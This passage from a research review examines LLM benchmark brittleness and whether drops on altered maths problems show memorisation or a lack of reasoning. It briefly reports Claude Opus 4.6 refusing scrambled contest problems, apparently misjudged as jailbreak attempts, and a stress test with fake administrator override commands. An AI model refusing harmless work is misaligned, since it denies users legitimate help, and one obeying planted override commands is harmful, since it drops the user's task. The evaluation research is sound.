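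No layout was best for every model, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one layout, the other led by at least two points in a different layout about 14% of the time. These models are now very old, and the gap between the best and worst layouts exaggerates what a typical user would notice, because it compares only the extremes, which can move further apart as researchers try more layouts.

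### Four kinds of edit in Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied a wider range of edits to newer models. They used six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and compared each model's score on the original questions with its score after each edit. The table gives the loss, in percentage points, from the most harmful edit of each kind, averaged over the six benchmarks:

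| Kind of edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level: typos, missing function words, stray spaces, split or merged words | 6.49 | 9.32 | 7.54 | 7.49 | 9.42 |
| Padding: quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends | 1.87 | 0.77 | 5.41 | 6.65 | 21.61 |
| Additions: a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase | 1.56 | 4.75 | 0.83 | 1.88 | 14.78 |
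| Paraphrase: new words, new sentence structure or both | 0.38 | 5.66 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Average of the four | 2.58 | 5.13 | 3.57 | 4.23 | 11.45 |

The largest loss was about 21 points, for Llama 3.1 8B with five quotation marks at each end of the prompt. The frontier models lost far less from padding, but word-level edits harmed all the models by similar amounts. Some of these edits change the text far more than ordinary typing mistakes would. The typo program gave each word a 50% chance of being misspelled, and the edit that harmed Claude most had a 10% chance of inserting up to ten spaces after each character.

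Combining edits can reduce accuracy more than making a single edit. On MMLU, some pairs of edits lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by up to about 45 points, and the loss depended on which edit came first.

Ten very different edits, from adding spaces around punctuation to paraphrasing the whole question, each lowered GPT-5's score by between 3.5 and 5.7 points. Adding the spaces lowered Claude's score by only 0.2 points. It is odd that such different edits led to such similar losses for GPT-5, and the losses may have a cause other than the edits, such as a difference in how the runs were set up or scored. GPT-5's loss from paraphrasing also varied greatly between benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

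A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure overstates the disruption because it includes cases where only two adjacent models swapped places, which can happen because of a few test items when their scores are close. One such swap lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94. Without solved examples in the prompt, the average correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91 for most edits, but below 0.70 for padding with quotation marks or line breaks.

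### Did the edits preserve the meaning?

Romanou and colleagues count an edit as meaning-preserving if the right answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to find it. To check the four riskiest edits (typos, deleted function words, split words and merged words), they used GPT-5 to compare 2,400 edited questions with their originals. It flagged only five as having lost something essential, for instance because the edit had broken up "greater than".

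Three experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with one another on 89% of the pairs and with GPT-5 on 94%. If GPT-5 was as lenient on this sample as on the larger one, most of the remaining 6% must be pairs that the experts marked as losing information and GPT-5 did not. Those pairs could explain part of a drop of four to six points. The judges also saw the original question beside the edited one, which makes a garbled word much easier to read. Nobody answered the edited questions without seeing the originals, so the check doesn't measure how much accuracy people would have lost.

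### Splitting the variance

An average loss does not reveal how often individual answers change. Romanou and colleagues therefore score each version of each item as 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and split the variance of these scores into two parts:

total variance = variance of the item averages + average variance within items

The item part is large when a model gets some items right in every version and others wrong in every version. The prompt part is large when it gets the same item right in one version and wrong in another. Brittleness is the prompt part divided by the total.

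Suppose a test has three items, each in four versions:

| Item | Correct answers | Item average | Variance within the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the twelve answers are correct, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance of the item averages is (0.25 + 0 + 0.25)/3 = 0.167, and the average variance within items is 0.25/3 = 0.083. Brittleness is therefore 0.083/0.25, or one third.

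The prompt part was about half of the total variance for most of the open models, and over a quarter of a smaller total for Claude and GPT-5. These shares are upper limits because the researchers ran each version only once, so the prompt part also includes any random variation in a model's answers to the same prompt.

A high score on this measure does not necessarily show brittle generalisation. A model that guessed afresh on each of four versions would have an expected brittleness of 75%, even though it had no underlying ability for a change in form to disrupt. On GPQA, more than half of the variance came from the prompt part. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models have reached similar levels of competence there, so they differ mainly in their sensitivity to form. Guessing seems at least as likely an explanation, because the questions are so hard.

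A low brittleness score does not rule out shortcuts either. A model that always picks the longest answer option will give the same answer to every version of the question, and score zero, if the edits leave that option the longest.

### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

A model can also lose marks because the scoring program fails to find its answer. For the multiple-choice tests, Romanou and colleagues told each model to put its answer letter inside a special tag, and the scoring program read only that tag. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, about half of what guessing would give, when the prompt included solved examples and was enclosed in quotation marks. Many of its replies probably had no readable letter, so the score is a poor measure of what the model knew.

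*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that rigid scoring accounts for much of the sensitivity researchers have measured. It compares how four open models rank across different prompts. The average rank correlation was 0.31 when a program matched answers by fixed rules, and 0.92 when a language model judged whether each reply meant the right thing. A drop is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report how many replies their scoring method could not parse, though this result doesn't show that every loss comes from scoring.

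Romanou and colleagues addressed this problem in a separate analysis of Claude by leaving out questions whose answers could not be extracted. In that analysis, three word-level edits lowered Claude's accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2%. In the main results, the same edits lowered it by 4.3 to 6.5 points. Unreadable answers may explain part of the difference, but the separate analysis also gave more weight to the larger benchmarks.

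Models have a similar problem when writing code. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, word-level edits reduced Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the damaged spelling into its programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs could not run even where their logic was right.

### Whether reasoning removes the problem

Brittlebench ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its results don't show how the model performs at its best. The prompt allowed all models to reason before giving an answer letter, but did not require it. When the researchers asked Claude to reason step by step, it got more questions right, but the loss from the three word-level edits fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

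Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested GPT-5.4 with and without extended reasoning. They changed one letter in a tenth of the words, either replacing it with a neighbouring key on the keyboard or swapping it with the next letter. The scores are averages over four benchmarks:

| Model | Original | Wrong key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no extended reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
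| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |

GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy with high reasoning than without it. The researchers tested this model on only 100 items per benchmark, so the 5.7-point gap on wrong-key typos comes from about 23 answers. That is too few to be confident that reasoning makes typos more harmful, but there is no sign that it removes the problem. Gu and Chen found the opposite for contrapositives, where extra reasoning repaired most of GPT-5.4-mini's failures. Reasoning may help more when a model has read the question correctly but must still draw the inference than when it has misread the question. Both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 have since had successors, so losses in the best current systems may differ in size.

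Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to the way models receive text as tokens, which are frequent strings of letters. A typo can break a familiar word into unusual fragments, while adding "um" or "you know" makes the prompt longer but leaves the other tokens intact. Swapping letters lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.5% to 56.9%, but adding filler words lowered it only to 84.0%.

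An intervention inside a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, supports this account. Typos lowered its accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems from 80% to 42%. Replacing the internal representations of damaged tokens with those of similar undamaged ones raised accuracy to 52%. A control for length gave less clear results. The model scored 66.2% with neutral extra words and 64.2% with wrong-key typos, but 68.2% with swapped letters, although the swaps broke up the words just as much.

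The mathematics results may also include faulty items. Zhu and colleagues report that numbers contributed most to the failures on GSM8K. If a typo turns 48 into 84, the correct answer changes, and a model that solves the edited problem correctly is marked wrong. Romanou and colleagues avoided this by keeping typos out of equations and mathematical expressions.

### Rewording and human readers

Paraphrasing did little harm to most models in Brittlebench, but GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and language models tend to write standard prose, which may be easier for other models than the original. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) moved away from standard prose by retelling medical exam cases as a patient might describe them, and 12 open clinical models lost about ten points on average. The program that wrote the retellings used a more random setting than the one used for the comparison texts,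 so the patient's voice may not be the only cause of the drop.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians and five models to read descriptions of patients and decide whether each patient should manage at home, see a clinician or have a test. Some versions changed or removed the patient's gender, and others made the tone more colourful or more uncertain. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three physicians on the original version. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

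On the original cases, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians 90.5%. The colourful tone then lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and that of Qwen2.5-32B by 15.9. A colourful retelling might have changed the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority view had stayed the same:

| | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
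| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The researchers had selected the cases on which physicians were stable, so the physicians' figure is not a fair measure of their stability. The models' losses are more informative because the rewording had apparently left the right decision unchanged in those cases. The models' recommendations also changed more than the physicians' did across the full set of cases. However, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), an earlier comparison, found that clinicians were more affected than models by cases that a language model had rewritten.

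These studies used older models and did not test the effect of typos. They suggest that some models are more sensitive to tone than experts are, but they don't show how many points a person would lose on Brittlebench's misspelt questions.

### What kind of failure is this?

Brittle generalisation explains most of these performance drops better than shortcuts do. A colon in the layout appears in every prompt, so it cannot indicate which answer is right, and a typo usually can't either. Both can still affect whether a model uses an ability it has. A model that needs a familiar layout depends on surface form, but this is not a shortcut in the usual sense, because the layout doesn't supply the answer. The model's ability is still narrower than its score on one layout suggests.

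Claude lost only 0.38 points under the most harmful kind of paraphrase, so verbatim memorisation is a poor explanation for its performance. It might still recognise a reworded question from its training data, and altered mathematics problems can test this possibility more directly.

Typos could still lower a score that came from shortcuts, because they can destroy the cue. If a typo turns "not" into "nto", a model that follows the negation rule from the first section may no longer recognise the word. It should then lose accuracy on examples where the cue agreed with the label and gain some on examples where the cue conflicted with it. A model that does the task but has trouble with misspellings should lose accuracy on both groups. A test with typos placed in known cue words could therefore tell the two models apart.

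## Do drops on altered reasoning problems show memorised solutions?

A common claim about language models is that they recite solutions from their training text instead of working them out. Researchers test this by changing the numbers or the question in a mathematics problem. This usually changes the right answer, so a model that has only memorised the old answer will get the altered problem wrong.

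### What recitation predicts

A model could have memorised an answer or a method. Suppose its training text contained this problem: "A shop orders 12 boxes of 8 pencils, and 5 pencils get lost. How many arrive?" The solution is 12 × 8 − 5 = 91. Two edits separate the possibilities:

| Problem | Right answer | Model that recites the answer | Model that recites the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91 | 91 | 91 |
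| 14 boxes instead of 12 | 107 | 91 | 107 |
| 5 boxes get lost instead of 5 pencils | 56 | 91 | 91 |

If models recite memorised solutions, accuracy should fall more on altered versions of problems they saw in training than on altered versions of similar problems they did not see. Their wrong answers should also fit the original problem, like the 91s in the table. A drop alone is weaker evidence, because harder arithmetic or longer text can cause one too.

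Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the default rules of familiar tasks instead of the details of single problems. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in base ten but 63 in base nine, where each column carries at nine. A model that recites ordinary sums would still answer 62. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, cites the study as evidence that models solve familiar problems by matching patterns. But most people would also make more mistakes in base nine, even though they understand addition. A lower score under new rules therefore supports recitation mainly if the wrong answers are the ones the old rules give.

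### New problems of the same kind

Many of these studies start from GSM8K, whose school mathematics problems need only the four basic operations. It has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 public test problems, which models may have seen in their training text. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote GSM1k, a new set in the same style, and compared models' scores on the two sets.

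Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own problems tended to lose more, which fits the first prediction. Greater difficulty alone would not obviously explain that link. The best models of the time lost little or nothing, and even those that lost most could solve many of the new problems.

A small loss can still hide a good deal of memorisation. Suppose a model has memorised a randomly chosen share *m* of the old problems and can solve a share *s* of problems of this kind without help from memory. It scores *s* on the new set and *m* + (1 − *m*)*s* on the old one, so the gap is

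*m* + (1 − *m*)*s* − *s* = *m*(1 − *s*).

If the model scores 72% on the new problems and 80% on the old ones, *m* is 0.08/0.28, or 29%. A model that solves 95% of new problems could score at most 5 points higher on the old ones, even if it had memorised them all. The small gaps of the best models therefore show that memorisation added little to their scores, but not that they had memorised nothing.

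*ThinkBench* (2025) reports a related contrast for AIME, an American contest for strong secondary-school students, after changing each problem's wording and scenario but keeping the knowledge needed to solve it. Reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 lost little on the 2024 contest and markedly more on AIME-500, a larger set of earlier problems. Older problems have had more time to spread online, so the larger loss also fits the first prediction. But a year's contest has only 30 problems, which makes small losses hard to measure. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), the same model's average score on the 2025 contest can differ by 5 to 10 points from one set of five runs to another.

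### New names and numbers in old problems

The best-known study of this kind is by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. This gave 50 new versions of the 100-problem test. They also made versions with extra clauses that change the answer, and versions with a clause that should not matter. They tested 25 models, all with eight solved examples in the prompt. The table gives some of the results, in per cent:

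| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Most models scored somewhat lower when the problems had new names and numbers. Each model's score also varied between the 50 versions of the test, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original problems were in the models' training data. They also hypothesised that the models replicate reasoning steps from that data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

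Chance alone produces a good deal of variation on a test this short. If a model answers each of *n* problems correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a model with 95% accuracy on 100 problems, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/100) = 0.022, or 2.2 points. Across 50 such tests, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about four and a half standard errors, or nearly 10 points. GPT-4o's scores had a smaller spread, from about 91% to 98%. o1-preview's drop from 96.0% to 92.7% is also less than two standard errors of its original score.

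In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) found no statistically significant difference between scores on the original and the new problems for 21 of the 25 models. Three models did significantly worse on the new problems and one did significantly better. They also compared the two scores across seven models from different families and found weak evidence of a general decline.

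Two of the four significant results rest on doubtful figures. Gemma 7B seems to fall from 50.0% to 25.6%, and Llama 3 8B seems to rise from 61.0% to 74.6%. But the published table gives each model exactly the same score on the new problems as its instruction-tuned version, which looks like a copying error because the two versions have different scores on the original problems.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a model's answers shouldn't be treated as chance events, because a model that truly understood a problem would answer all variants of it alike. They had found most of the drops significant using a test that treats the score on the original problems as exact. They accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

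Their reply is partly convincing, since a person who can solve a school problem rarely fails because the names are different. But inconsistent answers are a sign of unreliability, which brittle generalisation would produce. A model that makes random mistakes should make them as often on the original problem as on the new versions, whereas a model that has memorised solutions should do consistently better on the originals.

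Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, looked for that advantage by running 20 of the open models again. They compared each original problem with its own 50 versions to account for differences in difficulty between problems. Eight models showed a significant change. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 tests, so some of the effects are probably real. The other twelve models may still have had an advantage on the originals that was too small to detect with 100 problems.

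### Larger numbers in the new versions

The new numbers may have made the arithmetic harder. One template comes from a problem about 62 toys, 14 of which are bouncy balls. The template sets the total between 100 and 500 and the number of balls between 85 and 200, so it cannot produce the original problem.

Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes when adding numbers of various lengths, and used these error rates to estimate how changing the numbers would affect accuracy on the toy problem. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three operations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers, and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is nearly as large as the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole benchmark. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points, and its benchmark score did not drop. Both results fit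 the arithmetic explanation, although one template may not be typical of the other 99.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this objection and thought arithmetic unlikely to be the main cause. They checked the equations that Gemma 2 9B wrote in its solutions and found 98.9% of them correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. But a solution usually needs several equations, and with four per problem, the chance of getting them all right would fall from 95.7% to 93.4%. That is 2.3 points of the model's 7.9-point drop, so on these figures arithmetic explains less than a third of the loss.

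Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the full set of new versions contains larger numbers than the originals. When they accounted for the size of the numbers in each problem, four of the eight models that had shown a statistically significant change in performance no longer did.

They also changed the solved examples in the prompt to see what made the drop disappear. When they asked Phi-2 to write a short program instead of doing the calculation itself, it no longer did worse on the new versions, which suggests that its trouble was with arithmetic. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B showed the drop only with the standard GSM8K examples, and the size of the numbers explained little or none of it. The only explanation the researchers found for these two models was patterns learnt in training.

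They acknowledge that extreme sensitivity to prompt format could look the same. Changing the layout alone can shift a model's score by many points, as the previous section described. Recitation therefore remains a likely cause for two of the 20 models, both small and now old.

### Longer problems

Mirzadeh and colleagues also lengthened the problems. In one original problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which changes the answer to $24. A second added clause takes 25% off any bill over $10, which changes the answer to $18. Most models lost accuracy as clauses were added, and each clause lowered it more than the one before. The researchers saw this as consistent with pattern matching.

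Longer problems lower the score even if a model isn't reciting memorised solutions. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, solves about 95% of five-step problems (0.99⁵) but only about 90% of ten-step problems (0.99¹⁰). Ivanova and colleagues make the same point about arithmetic, where each extra operation is another chance for an error.

But occasional slips can't explain the whole decline. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 82.1% to 44.8% when the problems gained two clauses. If the model got each step right 99% of the time, a fall of that size would take about 60 extra steps, and at 95% it would take about 12. The added clauses must therefore have been much harder for this model than its usual steps, or have made the rest of the problem harder. Either could happen without memorised solutions. Without human scores, we also can't tell how much harder the longer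 problems are in general. o1-preview, by contrast, did about as well with the two extra clauses as without them.

### A clause that should not matter

The irrelevant clauses lowered scores far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, because small kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five and answered 185. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that the drop from the original problems to this version of the test was statistically significant for every model.

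But memorised solutions would not explain this failure. The irrelevant clause doesn't change the right answer, so a model that recited the solution to the original problem would get the altered one right. The models failed because they added a step to the original solution. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training problems contained only necessary information and that models learned to turn every statement into an operation. Such a rule would be a shortcut, since it works on ordinary school problems but fails here.

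In another test, the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause. Most of the models tested still used the extra number, although some weaker ones improved a lot. The models that did not improve can hardly have failed for lack of a method, since the prompt contained the method eight times.

A model might also use the extra information because it seems relevant. Whether that is a mistake depends on the added clause. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the task is to work out what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and gave $261.90. This is a clear error, because last year's prices don't affect what he pays now.

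Another problem is less clear. Someone buys ten loaves at $9 and ten muffins at $3, and the question asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The official answer is $60, which includes the donated items. Both o1 models left them out and answered $39. The word "if" suggests that the donation should affect the answer, so a person might well do the same.

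*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, examines how much of the drop comes from such clauses. The original items with irrelevant clauses are not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new clause for each problem, which gave 945 usable items. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the new clauses to be truly irrelevant. On all 945 items, GPT-4o lost about as much accuracy as in the original study. On the 117 items, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be due to chance. The post concludes that the models had reasonably guessed that the added information was there for a purpose.

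That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The filter rejected a clause saying that some items "were on sale for €12 each" the month before, which is much like the irrelevant price change in Liam's problem. It kept one saying that four of the boys in a group are siblings of some of the girls, which is unlikely to lead anyone to subtract. If GPT-5.5 labelled a clause ambiguous because the clause misled it too, the filter removed the items that other models would get wrong. Grammar tests checked by language models carry the same risk, as described earlier.

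The checkers also disagreed. Claude Opus passed 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, although the drops on its selection were also within chance. With only 117 items, a real loss of two or three points could go unnoticed. Still, the replication shows that recent models can ignore a plainly irrelevant number, and that faulty items may explain much of the original drop. To find out how much, researchers would have to measure how often people use the extra number when given the same items.

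### Edits that defeat the original method

A model that has memorised a method can still solve a problem when only the numbers change, as the row with 14 boxes shows. Detecting a memorised method therefore requires changes that stop the method from working. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) edited the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, in two ways. Simple edits leave the solution method intact. Hard edits also change little of the wording, but the original method no longer solves the problem. A model that applies the old method without checking whether it still fits should do well after simple edits and badly after hard ones.

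Comparing simple and hard edits helps control for some of the faults in the earlier tests. If unfamiliar wording or an unrecognised problem fully explained a drop, simple edits should cause it too. But the hard versions are designed to need more difficult problem-solving skills, so even a model that had memorised nothing would lose accuracy on them. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), another study of altered mathematics problems, makes the same point about the added complexity of the hard edits.

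Researchers can tell the two causes apart by looking at the wrong answers. In the pencil problem, a model that answers 91 after five boxes get lost has almost certainly used the old method, while one that answers 54 has probably made a slip in the new one. But the model that answers 91 may have learned from thousands of problems to multiply and subtract, and then misread this one. To show that it recited the solution to a particular problem, a researcher would also have to find fewer such errors when the original problem was not in the training text.

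### Newer models on the same hundred problems

Golsefid returned to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic and applied seven kinds of edit at several strengths, 4,473 altered items in all. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of them. In all rows except the first, heavily altered items count for more:

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
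| Original problems | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Rewording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

Scores for the two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, barely fell with surface edits or irrelevant sentences. GPT-4o-mini lost 21 points from irrelevant sentences, so at least one model still had this weakness. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because language models wrote and checked the irrelevant sentences, which differ from those Mirzadeh and colleagues used.

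All four models did worse when the problem came with conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild hint at the wrong operation to a command, supposedly from an administrator, to override the task. Golsefid counts a model as having collapsed when its accuracy falls below 80% of its own score on the original problems. All four collapsed at some strength of instruction, but o4-mini did so only at the strongest level and still scored 87.1% overall. These failures are not evidence of recitation, because the right answer stays the same and a model that recited the original solution and ignored the new instruction would still answer correctly.

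Adding an impossible premise tests recitation more directly. The edit makes the problem unanswerable, and the model should point that out. The three larger models did so in only 7% to 8% of cases. Otherwise, they mostly carried out the arithmetic and gave a number, as we would expect if they were reciting a familiar method where it no longer makes sense.

The models may also have treated the impossible premise as part of the story, as pupils often do with unrealistic word problems. The prompt encouraged this by asking for a final number but did not force it, because under the same prompt the models recognised 92% to 95% of the problems that lacked essential information. Phi-4-mini, the weakest model, recognised 47% of the impossible premises, so the failure does not simply reflect low ability. These figures are also less certain than those in the table, because GPT-4o-mini graded the replies,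 including its own, and Golsefid did not check its grades against human ones.

### Scrambled contest problems and frontier models

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on harder problems. They scrambled the text of the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests in 13 ways, for instance by reversing the words, mixing in a second problem letter by letter, or writing the text up and down the columns of a grid. The prompt included instructions for undoing the scrambling where needed. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Two open models, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B, lost 47% and 53%.

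Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled text. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the prompts as attempts to get round its restrictions. Refusals don't show whether the model could have solved the problems.

The benchmark is poorly suited to distinguishing robust reasoning from fragile memorisation, which is the purpose the researchers give it. Once a model has unscrambled the text, it has the original problem and can reproduce any solution it has memorised. The small losses of GPT-5.4 and Gemini therefore don't rule out memorisation. The open models' large losses don't establish it either, because a model that can't unscramble the text can't solve the problem, whether or not it has memorised the solution. On the same 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid but 65% when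 it ran up and down the columns, so the difference must come from reading the text. The researchers also marked the open models' answers wrong if they reached the length limit of 32,000 tokens.

A second experiment used unaltered problems. The models had to solve several contest problems in one reply, and only the last answer counted. All the open models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem when others came before it. A memorised solution to that problem would have been just as available in both cases, so the drop supports the point about long problems, that a longer chain of work can lower accuracy even when the problem is unchanged.

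These are the newest frontier models with such results available, and all three now have successors. Smaller reasoning models remain less stable. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that the performance of models trained on the written reasoning of larger ones still varied widely across simple variations of a single puzzle, although they did better on average than models without such training.

Edits by experts can also cause large drops, even in a capable open model. In the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on one olympiad problem fell from 70% to 20% after edits that kept the answer the same. The editors used their knowledge of mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions to make the problem misleading. A model that recognised the problem and recited its original answer would still have been correct. The edits may have stopped a model that had memorised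 the problem from recognising it, or they may have made the problem harder to understand. A result for one problem isn't enough to tell which.

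## Does a drop show that the model was not reasoning?

Researchers who take a drop as proof that a model was not reasoning often leave part of their argument unstated. In full, it runs like this:

1. A system that reasons gives the right answer whenever an edit leaves the demands of the task unchanged.
2. The model gave wrong answers after such an edit.
3. So the model was not reasoning.
4. So its original score came from shallow cues.

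In GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues came close to the third statement by hypothesising that current models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. The third statement follows if the first two are true. The claim about cues needs further support, because a model that wasn't reasoning could have memorised the answers instead.

### Reasoning people also make mistakes

Everyone sometimes fails on a harmless variation of a problem they can solve, so such a failure does not by itself show that a system isn't reasoning. Cognitive scientists therefore distinguish competence, which is what a system knows or can do, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction.

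One of his examples is what infants know about gravity. In psychologists' puppet shows, babies look longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so they seem to expect unsupported objects to fall. They still drop their favourite toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, but this may be only because they can't yet control their hands well.

Some edits that leave the logic of a problem unchanged affect people's answers too. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) tested people and language models on natural language inference, on syllogisms and on the Wason selection task, which asks what one must check to find out whether a rule holds. Both people and models answered more accurately when a problem's content supported the correct inference. For example, someone may accept the argument "All dogs are animals, all poodles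 are animals, so all poodles are dogs" because its conclusion is true. The flaw is easier to see with "cats" in place of "poodles", although the logic is the same.

A weaker premise is more plausible, namely that a system that reasons is less likely to show a drop than one that follows cues. A drop is then evidence whose strength depends on how much less likely it is:

odds of cue-following after the test = odds before × *P*(drop | cue-following) / *P*(drop | reasoning)

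Suppose a researcher initially thinks a model is equally likely to be following cues or reasoning fallibly, and that a cue-following model would have a 90% chance of showing the drop. If a fallible reasoner would have a 60% chance of showing it, the drop raises the probability that the model follows cues from 50% to only 60%. If a fallible reasoner would have a 10% chance, the drop raises that probability to 90%. The same drop can therefore be weak or strong evidence, and testing people on the edited items helps to show which.

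### Mistakes that people don't make

Sceptics can reply that people and models fail on different edits. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a clear example with digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of numbers that follow a rule. One cell is blank, and the task is to fill it in. The blank is normally at the bottom right, and the researchers moved it to a random position:

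| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Moving the blank made the problems no harder for people, but it lowered GPT-4's score by 33 points. When the researchers asked where the blank was, GPT-4 gave the correct position in all nine cases, so the drop did not come from failing to locate it. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to people's scores or GPT-4's, so GPT-4 did not need familiar numbers to solve the problems.

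GPT-4 was also sensitive to the order of answers when asked which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. It got all 18 problems right when the correct story came first, but only 13 when the correct story came second. People got 78% right in either order.

Even a strange error can have a superficial cause. Firestone describes nonsense patterns that image classifiers confidently label as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People would never describe the patterns that way, but the classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When he and a colleague made people choose from such labels too, people agreed with the classifiers more often than chance.

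The drop when the blank is moved may have a similar explanation. In the original grid, the missing number comes at the end, so GPT-4 can answer by continuing the text, which is what language models learn to do in training. When the blank is elsewhere, it has to fill a gap. Lewis and Mitchell did not test this explanation. If it is correct, GPT-4 could often find the rule but needed a particular layout to apply it, so its ability was narrower than people's.

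People and models are also tested under different conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people may get instructions, practice and attention checks while models get only the question. In the digit-matrix study, people first worked through an example and saw its solution, but GPT-4 did not. This difference could explain why GPT-4 alone did worse when the blank moved, but only if the example helped people more with the new layout than with the original one.

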